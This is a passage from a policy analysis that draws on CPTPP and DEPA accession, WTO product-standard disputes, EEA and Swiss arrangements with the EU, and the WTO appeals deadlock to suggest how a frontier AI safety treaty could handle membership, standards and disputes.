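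Ratification added another 17 months. The protocol was to take effect once the UK and every member had ratified it, but *Text of the Agreement*, from New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, describes a fallback that required fewer ratifications from 15 months after signature. This allowed the UK to become a member on 15 December 2024, although only a majority of the existing parties had ratified the protocol. Without the fallback, one slow parliament could have kept the UK out indefinitely. A frontier AI treaty could use a similar clause for new members.

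The UK took three years and ten months to join CPTPP, although it was rich, friendly with the members and already had most of the required laws. For less welcome applicants the written standards hardly matter, because the members decide by consensus which applicants to assess. China and Taiwan both applied in September 2021, according to La Nación's *Mientras Costa Rica frenó su ingreso, ocho países avanzan para unirse*, and neither has an accession working group. CPTPP's *Vancouver Statement* lists the "Auckland Principles" for selecting candidates: readiness to meet the standards, a record of keeping trade commitments, and recognition that decisions depend on consensus. Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *A New Approach to Managing CPTPP Accessions* calls an almost identical earlier list "not terribly helpful". That criticism seems fair, because an applicant can work on the first two conditions,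 but the third depends on the members' politics.

A bid can also fail after negotiations conclude. Costa Rica applied to join the CPTPP in August 2022 and concluded its talks in May 2026. Reuters' *Costa Rica drops bid to join Pacific trade pact, sacks trade minister* reports that on 28 October its president, Laura Fernández, dropped the bid after protests by farmers and dismissed the trade minister. She complained that the negotiators had kept the content secret, presumably meaning the terms of Costa Rica's own entry, since the CPTPP's text has been public for years. A month later the members opened talks with the United Arab Emirates, Indonesia and the Philippines, and set up an interim support office in Japan, according to SGGP's *CPTPP launches accession talks with UAE, Indonesia, Philippines*.

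Costa Rica had less trouble joining a lighter agreement, the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), in September 2026. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed DEPA in 2020, and South Korea joined in 2024. *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA)*, from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, lists eight more applicants, including China and Canada. DEPA has no tariffs to bargain over. In Peru's case, the members asked whether its existing laws, policies and practices showed that it could comply, and in January 2026 they concluded that they did, MLex (2026) reports. They reached that conclusion 14 months after the working group was created, by the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *Parties to Digital Economy Partnership Agreement announced substantive conclusive of Peru's accession*. Peru had already waited 18 months for the group, and it was still not a member in September.

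DEPA is also one of the few trade agreements with an article on AI. Under Article 8.2 of the *Text of the DEPA*, published by Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, the parties "shall endeavour to promote the adoption of ethical and governance frameworks" for trusted, safe and responsible AI. They must also try to take account of internationally recognised principles, such as transparency and fairness. A government could meet the duty to promote these frameworks just by publishing information about them.

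A party can take another to arbitration over the AI article, but an annex excludes the articles on data flows, the location of computing facilities, cryptography and discrimination against digital products from dispute settlement. Those articles restrict governments much more concretely. The parties evidently found compulsory adjudication easier to accept where none of them expected to lose a case.

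DEPA's joint committee decides by consensus, which it presumes if no party at the meeting objects. It approves the terms for new members and considers amendments, but each party must then approve an amendment through its own legal procedures. The EU-US aviation board, by contrast, can amend the annexes of its agreement itself. The DEPA committee's *Joint Committee Decision on Institutional Arrangements* (December 2025) introduced yearly meetings and a rotating chair, and allowed two or more parties to run projects without the rest. These arrangements help willing governments cooperate but give the committee no means of keeping a binding safety rule current.

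### Standards from outside bodies

The WTO leaves standard-setting to other bodies, but two of its agreements give those bodies' standards legal weight. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, whose definitions the CPTPP adopts, covers mandatory product rules, voluntary standards and the tests that show compliance. The Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures covers food safety and the health of animals and plants. Both aim to stop governments from using safety as a pretext for protecting domestic producers.

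Under Article 2.4 of the technical barriers agreement, a government that regulates a product must use any relevant international standard that exists or is nearly complete as a basis for its rules. It may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving its legitimate objective, for instance because of fundamental technological problems. Under Article 2.5, a panel will presume that a rule does not restrict trade unnecessarily if the rule follows the international standard and serves one of the objectives that the agreement names, such as human safety or national security. A complainant can try to prove otherwise.

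The food safety agreement works similarly but names its standard-setters. For food, it relies on the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies founded in the 1960s. A rule that conforms to a Codex standard is presumed legal. A government may set a stricter rule, but it must base that rule on a scientific risk assessment. If the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 allows a provisional rule based on the available information, provided the government seeks better evidence and reviews the rule within a reasonable time.

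These provisions gave nearly the force of law to documents that governments had treated as advice. After 1995, a country that ignored a Codex standard could lose a case over it, and delegations began to fight harder over the drafts. In July 1995 Codex adopted limits for hormone residues in beef by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. The drafters of an AI treaty should expect similar disputes in any technical body whose standards they make binding.

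### Sardines, tuna and hormones

In *EC–Sardines*, Peru challenged a 1989 European regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for preserved fish of one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, found mainly around Europe's coasts. Peru exported a Pacific relative, *Sardinops sagax*. A Codex standard allowed sellers to call such fish sardines if they added a qualifier, such as the country or species. In 2002 the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal tribunal, ruled for Peru. It found that the regulation was not based on the Codex standard, because the two contradicted each other, and that Peru had shown that a label like "Pacific sardines" would inform consumers adequately. The EU changed its rule in 2003.

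Two parts of the reasoning matter beyond this dispute. The EU objected that Codex had not adopted the standard by consensus, but the Appellate Body held that the agreement did not require consensus. It also held that Peru, as the complainant, had to prove that the standard was effective and appropriate for the EU's objectives, and that the EU did not have to prove the reverse. A government with an unusually strict rule is therefore in a better position than the text of Article 2.4 alone suggests.

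*US–Tuna II* concerned who can write an international standard. American law denied the "dolphin-safe" label to tuna caught by chasing and encircling dolphins, a method Mexican boats used in the eastern Pacific. Mexico argued that the United States should have used the definition from a regional dolphin conservation agreement to which both countries belonged. In 2012 the Appellate Body rejected this argument. It held that an international standard must come from a body open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, at every stage of its work. New countries could join the dolphin agreement only if its parties invited them by consensus, so its definition did not qualify as an international standard.

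Mexico won on another point, because the American rules were less strict about the dangers to dolphins from other fishing methods elsewhere. The United States revised the rules, and the WTO accepted the final version only in January 2019. The Appellate Body also treated the label as a mandatory rule because the law allowed no other way to claim that tuna was dolphin-safe, even though a company could sell tuna without the label. The WTO might treat an official "safe AI" label the same way.

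The openness requirement is the difficult one for AI. If a few national safety institutes agreed on a test among themselves, or if a treaty's members wrote one and admitted newcomers only by consensus, the test would probably not count as an international standard in trade law. It would still be legal, but a government that adopted it would get no presumption in its favour, and other WTO members would have no duty to use it. A standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which is open to standards bodies from every country, would probably qualify. But ISO's 2023 standard on AI management covers how companies organise their procedures, and sets no limits on what a model may be able to do.

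*EC–Hormones* tested the right of governments to set stricter protection than international standards provide. Since the 1980s the EU had banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The dispute covered six hormones, and for five of them Codex had either approved residue limits or found limits unnecessary. The United States and Canada, whose farmers used the hormones, complained in 1996. In 1998 the Appellate Body confirmed that the EU could aim for a higher level of protection than Codex, even zero risk. The EU could also rely on a minority of qualified scientists and did not have to quantify the risk. But the EU's studies showed only that the hormones in general could cause cancer. They did not examine residues in meat from treated cattle, so the ban was not based on an assessment of the risk it was supposed to prevent.

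The evidence about frontier AI currently looks a lot like Europe's evidence about hormones. There are general reasons to worry about a class of systems, but tests cannot show how likely a particular model is to cause a disaster. A treaty that required a specific risk assessment for every rule stricter than the common standard would probably favour whichever government wanted the least regulation, while a treaty that required no justification would let governments shut out foreign models on a pretext. Something like Article 5.7, with a fixed date for the review, seems the best compromise.

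### From committee to retaliation

Most disagreements over product rules never reach a WTO dispute panel. Governments must notify the WTO of draft rules that differ from international standards and may significantly affect trade, and they now send more than 4,000 notifications a year about technical barriers. A committee of all the members usually meets three times a year, where any member can ask another to explain or change a measure. Members have raised more than 800 such concerns since 1995, while only about a dozen disputes have led to a ruling under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. Some governments amend their drafts after these discussions, which is fairly easy to do because the rule is not yet law and nobody has accused them of a breach.

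If talking fails, the WTO's dispute procedure was designed to work as follows:

1. The complaining member requests consultations, which normally last up to 60 days.
2. It can then demand a panel, usually of three people. The Dispute Settlement Body, in which all members sit, must create the panel by the second request unless every member objects.
3. The panel hears both sides and reports within six to nine months.
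4. Either side can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which has 60 to 90 days to rule. It had seven members, three of whom heard each case, but it has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019.
5. The Dispute Settlement Body adopts the ruling unless every member objects, including the winner.
6. The loser gets a reasonable time to comply, with 15 months as a guideline. If it does not comply or agree on compensation, the winner can ask to suspend trade benefits of equal value, and the members again grant the request unless all of them object. Arbitrators settle any argument over the amount.

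Before 1995, the losing government could block a ruling by itself. The founders of the WTO changed this by treating silence as consent, as the drafters of the Chicago Convention had done in Article 90.

Losing a case does not force a government to change its rule, however. After *EC–Hormones* the EU kept its ban, and in 1999 arbitrators authorised annual retaliation worth $116.8 million for the United States and 11.3 million Canadian dollars for Canada. The United States put 100% duties on a list of European foods, including Roquefort cheese. The dispute eased only with agreements in 2009 and 2011, under which the EU kept the ban and, in exchange, opened a larger quota for hormone-free beef.

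That outcome is sensible for beef but would be bad for frontier AI. Arbitrators can measure lost exports, and duties of the same value roughly restore the bargain. They could not calculate the value of a skipped safety test, and a rich state might gladly pay to skip one. A WTO member also owes nothing for the period before its time to comply runs out, and a model can spread around the world in much less than 15 months. An AI agreement could usefully copy the rule, found in both the WTO and DEPA, that lets the winner of a dispute suspend benefits in a different subject if suspending them in the same one would not be practicable or effective. An injured state could then restrict trade instead of relaxing its own safety rules.

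### Would trade law reach national AI safety rules?

Trade law already applies among all the states that host frontier developers, since the United States, China, the EU's members and the United Kingdom all belong to the WTO. The WTO's food safety agreement is not relevant here because it deals with pests, diseases and contaminants. Which of the other agreements applies depends partly on whether a model is a good, a service or neither, and WTO members have never settled this question for downloaded products.

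| National rule | WTO agreement likely to apply |
|---|---|
| Safety tests for a car or medical device that contains a model | Technical barriers agreement, since the product is a good |
| Licence for a foreign model that people use online | General Agreement on Trade in Services |
| Conditions on releasing downloadable model weights | Disputed |
| Export controls on training chips | Goods rules, which restrict export bans |
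| Training cap or weight security duty for domestic developers | Probably none, unless the rule also affects imports |

The EU notified its draft AI Act to the technical barriers committee in 2021, so it evidently thought that at least part of the law might count as a product rule. For goods, the main tests would be whether the rule discriminates against foreign products, restricts trade more than necessary and uses relevant international standards. A well-designed safety rule should pass these tests. Rules on how developers train a model are harder to classify, because the agreement covers production methods only if they relate to the product's characteristics, and lawyers disagree about how close the relation must be.

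For services, a government's obligations depend largely on what it promised in its schedule of commitments. In *US–Gambling* (2005), the Appellate Body ruled that an American ban on online betting from abroad amounted to a quota of zero and broke a commitment that the United States said it had never meant to make. It accepted that the ban served to protect public morals, but the defence failed because American law appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. A government that suspended a foreign chatbot for failing a safety test could face a similar ruling if it had committed to open its market for computer services and did not apply the test to its own developers. It might also invoke the security exception, as the United States did when China challenged its chip controls in 2022.

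Regional agreements could obstruct inspectors more directly. Article 14.17 of the CPTPP forbids a member to demand access to the source code of mass-market software from another member as a condition of sale, though it exempts software for critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether model weights count as source code, since nobody writes them as a program, but the article could well cover the code that trains and runs a model. A footnote to the CPTPP's definition of "digital product" also leaves open the larger question of whether electronic trade in such products is trade in goods or in services.

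### What a safety treaty should say about trade

The drafters of a frontier AI agreement would do well to state in the text how it relates to trade law. For states that belong to both the safety agreement and a trade agreement, they can provide that measures the safety agreement requires do not breach trade commitments, and that the safety agreement's own body hears disputes about those measures. DEPA instead lets the complaining party choose between DEPA's own arbitration and the WTO. The text should also give authorised inspectors access to code and weights, despite clauses like Article 14.17, and require them to protect trade secrets.

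None of this would bind a WTO member that stayed outside the treaty. That member could still complain to the WTO if a party restricted its models, including through the import bans on uncertified AI that some proposals contain. The best protection against such complaints is to apply the same tests to domestic and foreign developers, and to accept equivalent tests from non-members. The drafters could also let every WTO member's standards body help write the treaty's technical standards, which would satisfy the openness test from *US–Tuna II*, while reserving votes under the treaty itself for states that accepted its duties. However, states with no intention of adopting the standards could then help to write them, or delay them.

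WTO members can also waive their rules. In 2003 they did so for the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme whose participants ban trade in rough diamonds with outsiders. But a waiver in practice needs consensus, and so does adding a new agreement to the WTO rulebook. Opponents have twice blocked an agreement on electronic commerce from being added, and in March 2026 its supporters, who represent about 70% of world trade, decided to bring it into force among themselves (The Manila Times' *PH joins push to adopt global digital trade rules* (2026)). An AI safety agreement that needed the whole WTO's approval could be delayed just as long.

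## European regional agreements since 1992: joint committees and common courts

The European Economic Area (EEA) binds Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which are outside the EU, to much of EU law, including the changes the EU keeps making to it. Its founders wanted more uniformity than ICAO or the WTO requires. They wanted the same rules to apply in the same way in every participating country, although some would have no vote on them.

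The European Community (now the EU) and its member states signed the *Agreement on the European Economic Area* in May 1992 with seven members of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), a looser trade group. Swiss voters rejected the agreement that December, and it entered into force in January 1994 without Switzerland. Austria, Finland and Sweden joined the EU in 1995, which left three EFTA states in the agreement. These three take part in the EU's internal market, in which goods, services, capital and workers move freely, but they set their own tariffs on imports from the rest of the world.

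### How an EU law reaches Norway

A new EU law does not apply in Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway until the EEA Joint Committee adds it to an annex of the EEA Agreement. The committee meets about once a month and decides by agreement between the EU and these three EFTA states "speaking with one voice", so any one of the three can block a law for all of them. The committee can adapt a law, for example by replacing an EU authority with an EFTA one, but otherwise it adopts the EU's text unchanged. If a country's constitution requires parliamentary approval, the decision takes effect only after that approval.

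A simple veto would soon cause the two sides' laws to diverge, so Article 102 attaches consequences to refusal. The committee must try to act early enough for a new law to apply on both sides at the same time. If it cannot agree, it has six months to find another solution, such as accepting that the EFTA states' own law is equivalent. If that fails, the affected part of the annex is automatically suspended after another six months, unless the committee decides otherwise. A state that rejected one banking rule could lose the market access that depended on related rules. Companies and individuals would keep the rights they had already acquired.

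The clause has a weakness, because the state that refused a new law has a say when the Joint Committee assesses which part of an annex the law affects. In the agreement's first thirty years, the parties never let a suspension take effect. In 2011, Norway's government announced it would not accept a 2008 EU directive on postal services, but a new government reversed the decision in 2013. Norway properly implemented the directive only in 2016, six years late, according to Euractiv's *Les pays de l'EEE dans le collimateur de Bruxelles pour leur retard* (2026). Suspension would also have hurt EU companies that did business in Norway, which gave the EU a reason to wait.

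### Five years for one aviation regulation

Regulation 216/2008 set common rules for aviation safety in the EU and defined the powers of EASA. The EFTA Court's *Judgment of the Court* (2026) gives most of the dates in its history and in that of its successor, Regulation 2018/1139:

| Step | Regulation 216/2008 | Regulation 2018/1139 |
|---|---|---|
| EU adopts it | 20 February 2008 | 4 July 2018 |
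| Joint Committee incorporates it | 19 December 2011 | 28 April 2023 |
| It enters into force for the EFTA states | 1 March 2013 | 16 July 2024 |
| Total delay | 5 years | 6 years |

The last step, which includes parliamentary approval, took a little over fourteen months each time. Most of the delay came before the Joint Committee's decision, presumably while officials negotiated over how the regulation should apply. Letting new annexes apply provisionally, before parliaments approved them, would therefore have shortened only the smaller part of the delay.

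The three countries kept applying older EU aviation rules in the meantime, so their airlines were still regulated. But the EU repealed Regulation 216/2008 in September 2018, and the EFTA states remained formally bound by it for nearly six years afterwards.

Another aviation safety rule, Regulation 2016/1199 on helicopter flights to offshore platforms, has taken even longer. Norwegian unions and the oil industry opposed it because they feared that foreign operators would serve North Sea platforms under weaker supervision. The EEA Joint Committee (2026) still listed it as unresolved in May, almost ten years after the EU adopted it. The same list includes a 2003 regulation on genetically modified food.

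These are extreme cases, and the overall backlog is less alarming because it has shrunk relative to the volume of new legislation. The Joint Committee counted 595 EU acts awaiting incorporation in April 2026, 214 of which had passed their EU compliance date less than six months earlier. Euractiv gives a higher count of 671, a record, up from 506 in 2014. But EFTA registered 807 new acts in 2025, compared with 300 to 400 a year a decade earlier. The backlog has therefore gone from roughly a year and a half of new legislation to about ten months, so the committee seems to have become faster while its workload doubled.

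The European Commission is not satisfied with that. Nicolas von Lingen, who heads its unit for the EEA countries, said in September 2026 that the agreement does not provide for any inherent delay and that the backlog is a legal matter as well as a technical one. He is right about the text. But an average delay of several months may be about the best that a consensus committee can manage with this many rules, and the politically difficult ones will take years. The parties to a frontier AI agreement would have far fewer rules to update, but many of them would be politically difficult.

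### Why the EU's judges rejected the first EEA court

The founders of the EEA also had to choose who would interpret the shared rules. Their first draft created an EEA Court with five judges from the EU's own Court of Justice and three from the EFTA countries. It would have heard disputes between the two sides and cases against EFTA states. The Commission asked the Court of Justice to review the plan, and in Opinion 1/91, in December 1991, the Court found it incompatible with the EU's founding treaties.

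Much of the EEA agreement repeats EU law word for word. The Court of Justice pointed out that identical words can have different meanings in treaties with different aims, and that the EEA was about free trade and competition, while the EU's treaties aimed at much deeper integration. Yet the draft agreement required both sets of rules to stay uniform. If the EEA Court interpreted a copied rule, the Court of Justice would have had to read the original the same way, so an outside body would have controlled the meaning of EU law.

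The draft had other faults. To decide who was responsible in a dispute, the EEA Court would have had to rule on whether the EU or its member states held a particular power, a question for the Court of Justice alone. Judges who sat on both courts might have had to decide the same point twice with different aims. Courts in EFTA countries could have asked the Court of Justice for interpretations that they were free to ignore.

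In Opinion 1/91, the judges accepted that the EU may submit to a court created by a treaty to interpret that treaty. They objected to a court whose rulings on rules copied from EU law would bind the EU in its internal affairs.

The negotiators dropped the EEA Court, and the Court of Justice accepted the revised plan in Opinion 1/92 in April 1992. The plan gave the EFTA states their own institutions. The EFTA Surveillance Authority monitors Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway much as the Commission monitors EU members, and it can take them to the EFTA Court, which has no jurisdiction over the EU. The Joint Committee reviews the case law of both courts and tries to keep it consistent. The Court of Justice approved this on condition that the committee's decisions could not affect the Court's own case law.

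If the EU and an EFTA state disagree about a rule copied from EU law, they first take the dispute to the Joint Committee. If the committee does not settle it within three months, they can agree to ask the EU's Court of Justice for a ruling. Either side can demand arbitration over the scope or duration of emergency trade measures, but the arbitrators may not interpret the copied rules. Norway therefore has no neutral court in which to argue that the EU has misread a copied rule, and it can get a ruling from the EU's own court only if the EU agrees.

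### A pension case and a trade dispute

In June 2026, the EFTA Court decided a case about a rule that the Joint Committee had never adopted. An employee of Iceland's aviation authority had moved to EASA in Cologne in 2009 and wanted to transfer his Icelandic pension rights to the EU's pension scheme. Regulation 216/2008 provided that the EU's Staff Regulations "shall apply" to EASA's staff, and those regulations include a right to such transfers. Iceland argued that the Joint Committee had incorporated Regulation 216/2008 but not the Staff Regulations, and that a mere reference could not bind it to a separate law.

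In Case E-30/24, the EFTA Court ruled against Iceland. It held that the reference would have no effect if every law it pointed to also had to be in an annex. It added that Iceland could not have the benefits of full participation in EASA, including jobs for its citizens, without the matching obligations. The ruling was narrow because it relied on the explicit words "shall apply" and covered only the pension fund for state employees, as the Surveillance Authority had not proved its case against other funds.

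Drafters of technical annexes for frontier AI would run into the same problem, since an annex on testing would almost certainly refer to standards written elsewhere. They should state whether such a reference binds the parties, and whether it includes later amendments to the standard. The case was also slow. The employee complained to the Surveillance Authority in June 2019 and waited seven years for a judgment, and by then a new regulation had replaced the one at issue.

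A more serious dispute began in November 2025, when the Commission set three-year quotas on duty-free imports of ferro-alloys, which are used in steelmaking, from countries including Norway and Iceland. Article 112 of the EEA agreement allows a party to take such safeguard measures on its own if it faces serious and lasting economic difficulties in a sector or region. Iceland's foreign minister said at that month's EEA Council meeting that the Commission had never used the article before (EEA Council, 2026).

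At that meeting, Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said the conditions for using Article 112 were not met and that the Commission had repurposed it to extend ordinary WTO safeguards to EEA partners. Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis replied that the agreement permits safeguards and that the EFTA states belong to the internal market but not to the EU's common trade policy. He also noted that the EU had exempted these states from its steel safeguards.

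Dombrovskis was right that the power to impose quotas exists, but Eide's complaint shows how little the agreement protects smaller parties when the larger one uses it. Arbitrators could examine the scope and duration of the quotas. It is less clear whether they could also decide if the conditions for any quota were met, which was Norway's main objection. Norway and Iceland could take proportionate countermeasures, but a trade conflict would hurt them far more than it would hurt the EU. Eide instead proposed consultations every three months and closer technical talks on trade. A frontier AI agreement will probably need an emergency clause too, since a government may have to block a dangerous model before any committee can meet. The ferro-alloy dispute is a good reason to let arbitrators rule on whether an emergency existed, not only on how long the response may last.

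### The European Common Aviation Area

In the late 1990s, the EU began negotiating an aviation agreement with its neighbours, most of which hoped to become members. The Court of Justice examined the draft in Opinion 1/00, in April 2002, and reduced its earlier reasoning to two tests. The agreement must leave the essential powers of the EU and its institutions unchanged, and its procedures for interpreting rules and settling disputes must not bind the EU, in its internal affairs, to a particular reading of its own law. The draft met both tests because it left the Court of Justice with final authority to interpret the rules copied from EU law.

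Most of the candidate countries then joined the EU, so the version that governments signed in June 2006 mainly concerned south-eastern Europe. It created the European Common Aviation Area among the EU and its members, Norway, Iceland, Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Bulgaria, Croatia, Macedonia, Montenegro, Romania, Serbia and the UN administration in Kosovo. Ratification took more than eleven years, and the agreement entered into force only in December 2017, but parties that were ready could apply it provisionally among themselves in the meantime.

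An annex lists the EU laws that the partners must adopt, on subjects from airworthiness and air traffic control to passengers' rights. Each south-eastern partner has its own protocol, which divides its entry into stages. When a partner believes it has met the conditions for the next stage, it asks for an assessment, and the EU decides whether it may move on. Its airlines gain more routes as it advances, from flights between their home country and the EU to full access to the common market.

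The European Common Aviation Area handles entry better than the WTO or the CPTPP in one respect, because it admits a country early and grants the benefits in stages as the country shows that it meets the area's standards. A frontier AI agreement could likewise accept a new party's incident reports from the first day but recognise its model tests only after inspectors had examined its safety institute. The inspectors would need to be more independent than those in the aviation area, where one party judges the others.

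The joint committee of the aviation area generally decides by unanimity and updates the annex when EU law changes. It also hears disputes. If it fails to resolve one within four months, the parties can take it to the Court of Justice, whose decision is final. Countries that want to join the EU can accept this because they would come under that court as members anyway, but hardly any other country would let the other party's court decide.

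### Switzerland's search for a middle way

After its voters rejected the EEA, Switzerland negotiated a series of separate agreements with the EU. Most are static, meaning they refer to the law as it stood when they were signed unless both sides agree to an update. In May 2021, the Swiss government broke off talks on a common institutional framework. New EU rules on medical devices began to apply the same day, and the EU declined to update their mutual recognition agreement to cover them. Swiss manufacturers of new devices could no longer rely on the agreement and had to appoint representatives inside the EU. Part of the agreement had become useless because EU rules had changed, although neither side had breached or cancelled it.

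A new package of agreements that negotiators completed in December 2024 would replace this with dynamic alignment in several fields, including air transport, product testing and the free movement of workers. The EU would consult Switzerland while drafting relevant laws, and joint committees would add those laws to the agreements. Switzerland would keep its usual approval procedures, including referendums, so it could still refuse a law and accept the consequences.

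If a joint committee cannot settle a dispute, either side may take it to an arbitration panel. If the panel needs an interpretation of EU law to decide the case, it must ask the Court of Justice for one and follow it. The panel then applies that interpretation to the facts and decides the case. If the loser does not comply, the other side may take compensatory measures, and the panel can check that they are proportionate.

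Swiss opponents object that foreign judges would still decide. The objection has some merit, because most of the shared rules are EU law and the EU Court of Justice's interpretation would often determine the outcome. Still, the arrangement gives Switzerland protections that Norway lacks, since neither side can stop a case from being heard and a neutral panel limits the penalty for refusing a rule. Under Article 102 of the EEA agreement, the penalty is formally automatic but has never been applied.

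The package is not yet in force. The Swiss parliament has to approve it, and opponents can then force a popular vote. The government wants a simple majority of voters to be enough, while some opponents want to require a majority of the cantons as well.

### What the EU could accept in an AI treaty

The EU would want to be a party to any serious agreement on frontier AI, so its court's conditions would constrain the drafters. They might copy definitions and duties from the EU's AI Act, since it is the most detailed law available. If a treaty body could then issue binding interpretations of the copied text, the agreement might fail for the same reason as the first EEA court. Sending such questions to the Court of Justice, as the Swiss package does, would satisfy the EU, but the United States and China seem very unlikely to agree to it.

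A safer course is to write the treaty's duties in its own words and confine its tribunal to interpreting those words. In Opinion 1/17 (2019), the Court of Justice accepted an investment tribunal in the EU's trade agreement with Canada partly because that tribunal was confined in this way. It may take EU law into account only as a fact, and its reading of that law does not bind the EU's courts. The treaty and the AI Act could gradually diverge, leaving developers with two similar but different sets of duties, but a tribunal that every party could accept seems worth that disadvantage.

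### The AI Act has not reached the EEA

The EU adopted the AI Act on 13 June 2024. As of early November 2026, Norway was still preparing its legislation, and the Joint Committee had not incorporated the Act into the EEA agreement. In a memorandum included in europalov.no's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*, last updated in December 2024, the Norwegian government called the Act acceptable and promised to prioritise rapid implementation, so reluctance does not explain the delay.

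The Commission did not originally mark its proposal for the AI Act as relevant to the EEA, and a Norwegian working group confirmed only in 2023 that it was. The Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise the developers of general-purpose AI models. Nav, Norway's labour and welfare agency, cites the government's view that EU institutions cannot make decisions that bind people or companies in Norway. The Joint Committee therefore has to write an adaptation that assigns these powers to another body.

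Financial regulation offers one solution. The EU created three financial supervisory authorities in 2010, and after years of negotiation the Joint Committee added the rules on them to the EEA Agreement in 2016. The EFTA Surveillance Authority now takes the binding decisions for the three countries, based on drafts from the EU's authorities. This arrangement preserves formal independence but would add little expertise if applied to frontier models.

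The EU has also amended the AI Act while Norway has been trying to adopt it. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), amendments that postponed the duties for high-risk systems took effect on 27 July 2026. Norway opened a consultation on them on 30 October (Teige, *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway*, 2026). According to Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026), the government had planned for its AI law to apply from late summer 2026. It now hopes to present a bill in spring 2027, but that depends on the talks with the EU.

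The delay in extending the EU's AI Act to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein has done little immediate damage. Norwegian companies must follow the Act anyway if their systems are used in the EU, and none of the leading frontier developers is based in the three countries. But in August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models, and that power does not extend to Norway. Norway has needed more than two years to adopt the Act, even though its government is willing, its civil service is capable, and a standing committee exists for this purpose. A treaty among rivals therefore cannot rely on the same procedure.

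### Rules without a vote

The EFTA states are expected to apply EU laws, but they have no ministers in the Council of the EU and no members in the European Parliament, the two bodies that adopt those laws. Norwegians have long complained of "fax democracy", in which the EU sends instructions for Norway to carry out.

The EFTA states have a say before the EU votes. Article 99 of the *Agreement on the European Economic Area* requires the Commission to seek advice from their experts as it does from experts in EU countries. It must send them its proposals, and either side can request further consultations while the EU is deciding. Their experts also help to prepare many of the detailed measures that the Commission adopts. The EFTA states use these rights regularly. Between November 2025 and May 2026 they submitted joint comments on subjects including proposed laws on space activities and critical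 medicines, according to the EEA Joint Committee. They also take part in 19 specialised EU agencies.

Consultation has the most influence while the Commission is still drafting, so it is a poor substitute for a vote on late changes, which fast-moving technology tends to produce. Norway submitted its views on the Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act, but that proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The Council and the Parliament added them later, after ChatGPT had made such models a political issue. The EFTA states could still lobby at that stage, but they have no seats in the institutions that negotiated the final text.

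The EFTA states can delay internal market laws in a way that EU members often cannot. A qualified majority in the Council can outvote Denmark on such a law, which then applies in Denmark anyway. Iceland can refuse its consent in the Joint Committee and, judging by the record, delay the law for years without losing market access. The three governments have exchanged a vote on the rules for considerable control over when the rules apply to them, and their voters seem to tolerate this. In August 2026, Icelanders voted against continuing talks on EU membership, which would have given their country a vote on EU rules. Their prime minister took the result as a sign that most people were content with the present arrangement, though the EEA was not on the ballot.

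The three EFTA states in the European Economic Area accept less influence over the rules in return for access to a much larger market. They have about six million people, while the EU has about 450 million. Countries without frontier developers might accept similar terms in an AI agreement if adopting its rules gave them access to the best models or to training chips. The United States and China would not adopt each other's rules this way, so any agreement between them would have to give both a vote on every change.

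## Trade and aviation dispute bodies under pressure, 2016 to 2026

The WTO and ICAO are a better guide than the EFTA Court to a treaty that would include both the United States and China. They have to settle disputes among nearly all states, including enemies, whereas the EFTA Court judges three friendly countries that want access to the same market. Both came under heavy strain after 2016. The United States shut down the WTO's appeals tribunal, and ICAO's Council had to rule on disputes over an air blockade and the shooting down of a passenger aircraft.

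### How the United States stopped WTO appeals

The WTO's member governments filled each seat on the Appellate Body by consensus for a four-year term, so a single government could keep a seat empty. In May 2016 the Obama administration refused a second term to Seung Wha Chang of South Korea because it objected to rulings he had joined. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. By 11 December 2019 only one member remained, so the body could no longer hear appeals.

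The WTO's founders made it almost impossible to block a ruling, but they still required ordinary consensus to appoint Appellate Body members. They avoided this mistake with dispute panels, whose members the WTO's director-general appoints if the parties cannot agree. The Appellate Body had no such fallback, and the drafters of an AI treaty should include one for any tribunal they create.

Washington's main complaint is that the Appellate Body invented obligations that governments had never negotiated. The best-known example concerns "zeroing", a way of calculating duties on dumped goods, which are goods sold abroad for less than at home. If a company sells one item abroad for $10 less than its home price and another for $10 more, the average difference is zero. An authority that uses zeroing counts the second sale as 0 instead of −10, so it finds average dumping of $5. The Appellate Body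 repeatedly ruled against this American practice. The think tank ECIPE's *WTO in the Age of Trump* calls zeroing rarely justified, but acknowledges that the anti-dumping agreement has grey areas.

The United States also objected that the Appellate Body missed its 90-day deadline, treated its earlier rulings as precedents and let members finish cases after their terms had ended. Other governments shared some of these concerns but did not want to close the tribunal over them. Howse's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* points out that the Biden administration did not lift the block either. On 24 November 2026, Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed to start filling the seats. It was the group's 102nd attempt, and the United States refused again, citing 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed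 by the United States* (2026).

### Appeals into the void

The WTO cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can block its adoption indefinitely by appealing to a tribunal that has no members. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void".

The director of the WTO's legal affairs division counted 25 such appeals in September 2026, four of them from the past year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). The encyclopedia article *Appellate Body* gives a WTO figure of 32 for April 2025, which probably includes appeals that were already pending when the tribunal stopped working. The United States had brought two of those 32 cases and was the defendant in eleven. The other 19 were between other governments, which could also avoid a binding ruling by appealing once the United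 States had closed the tribunal.

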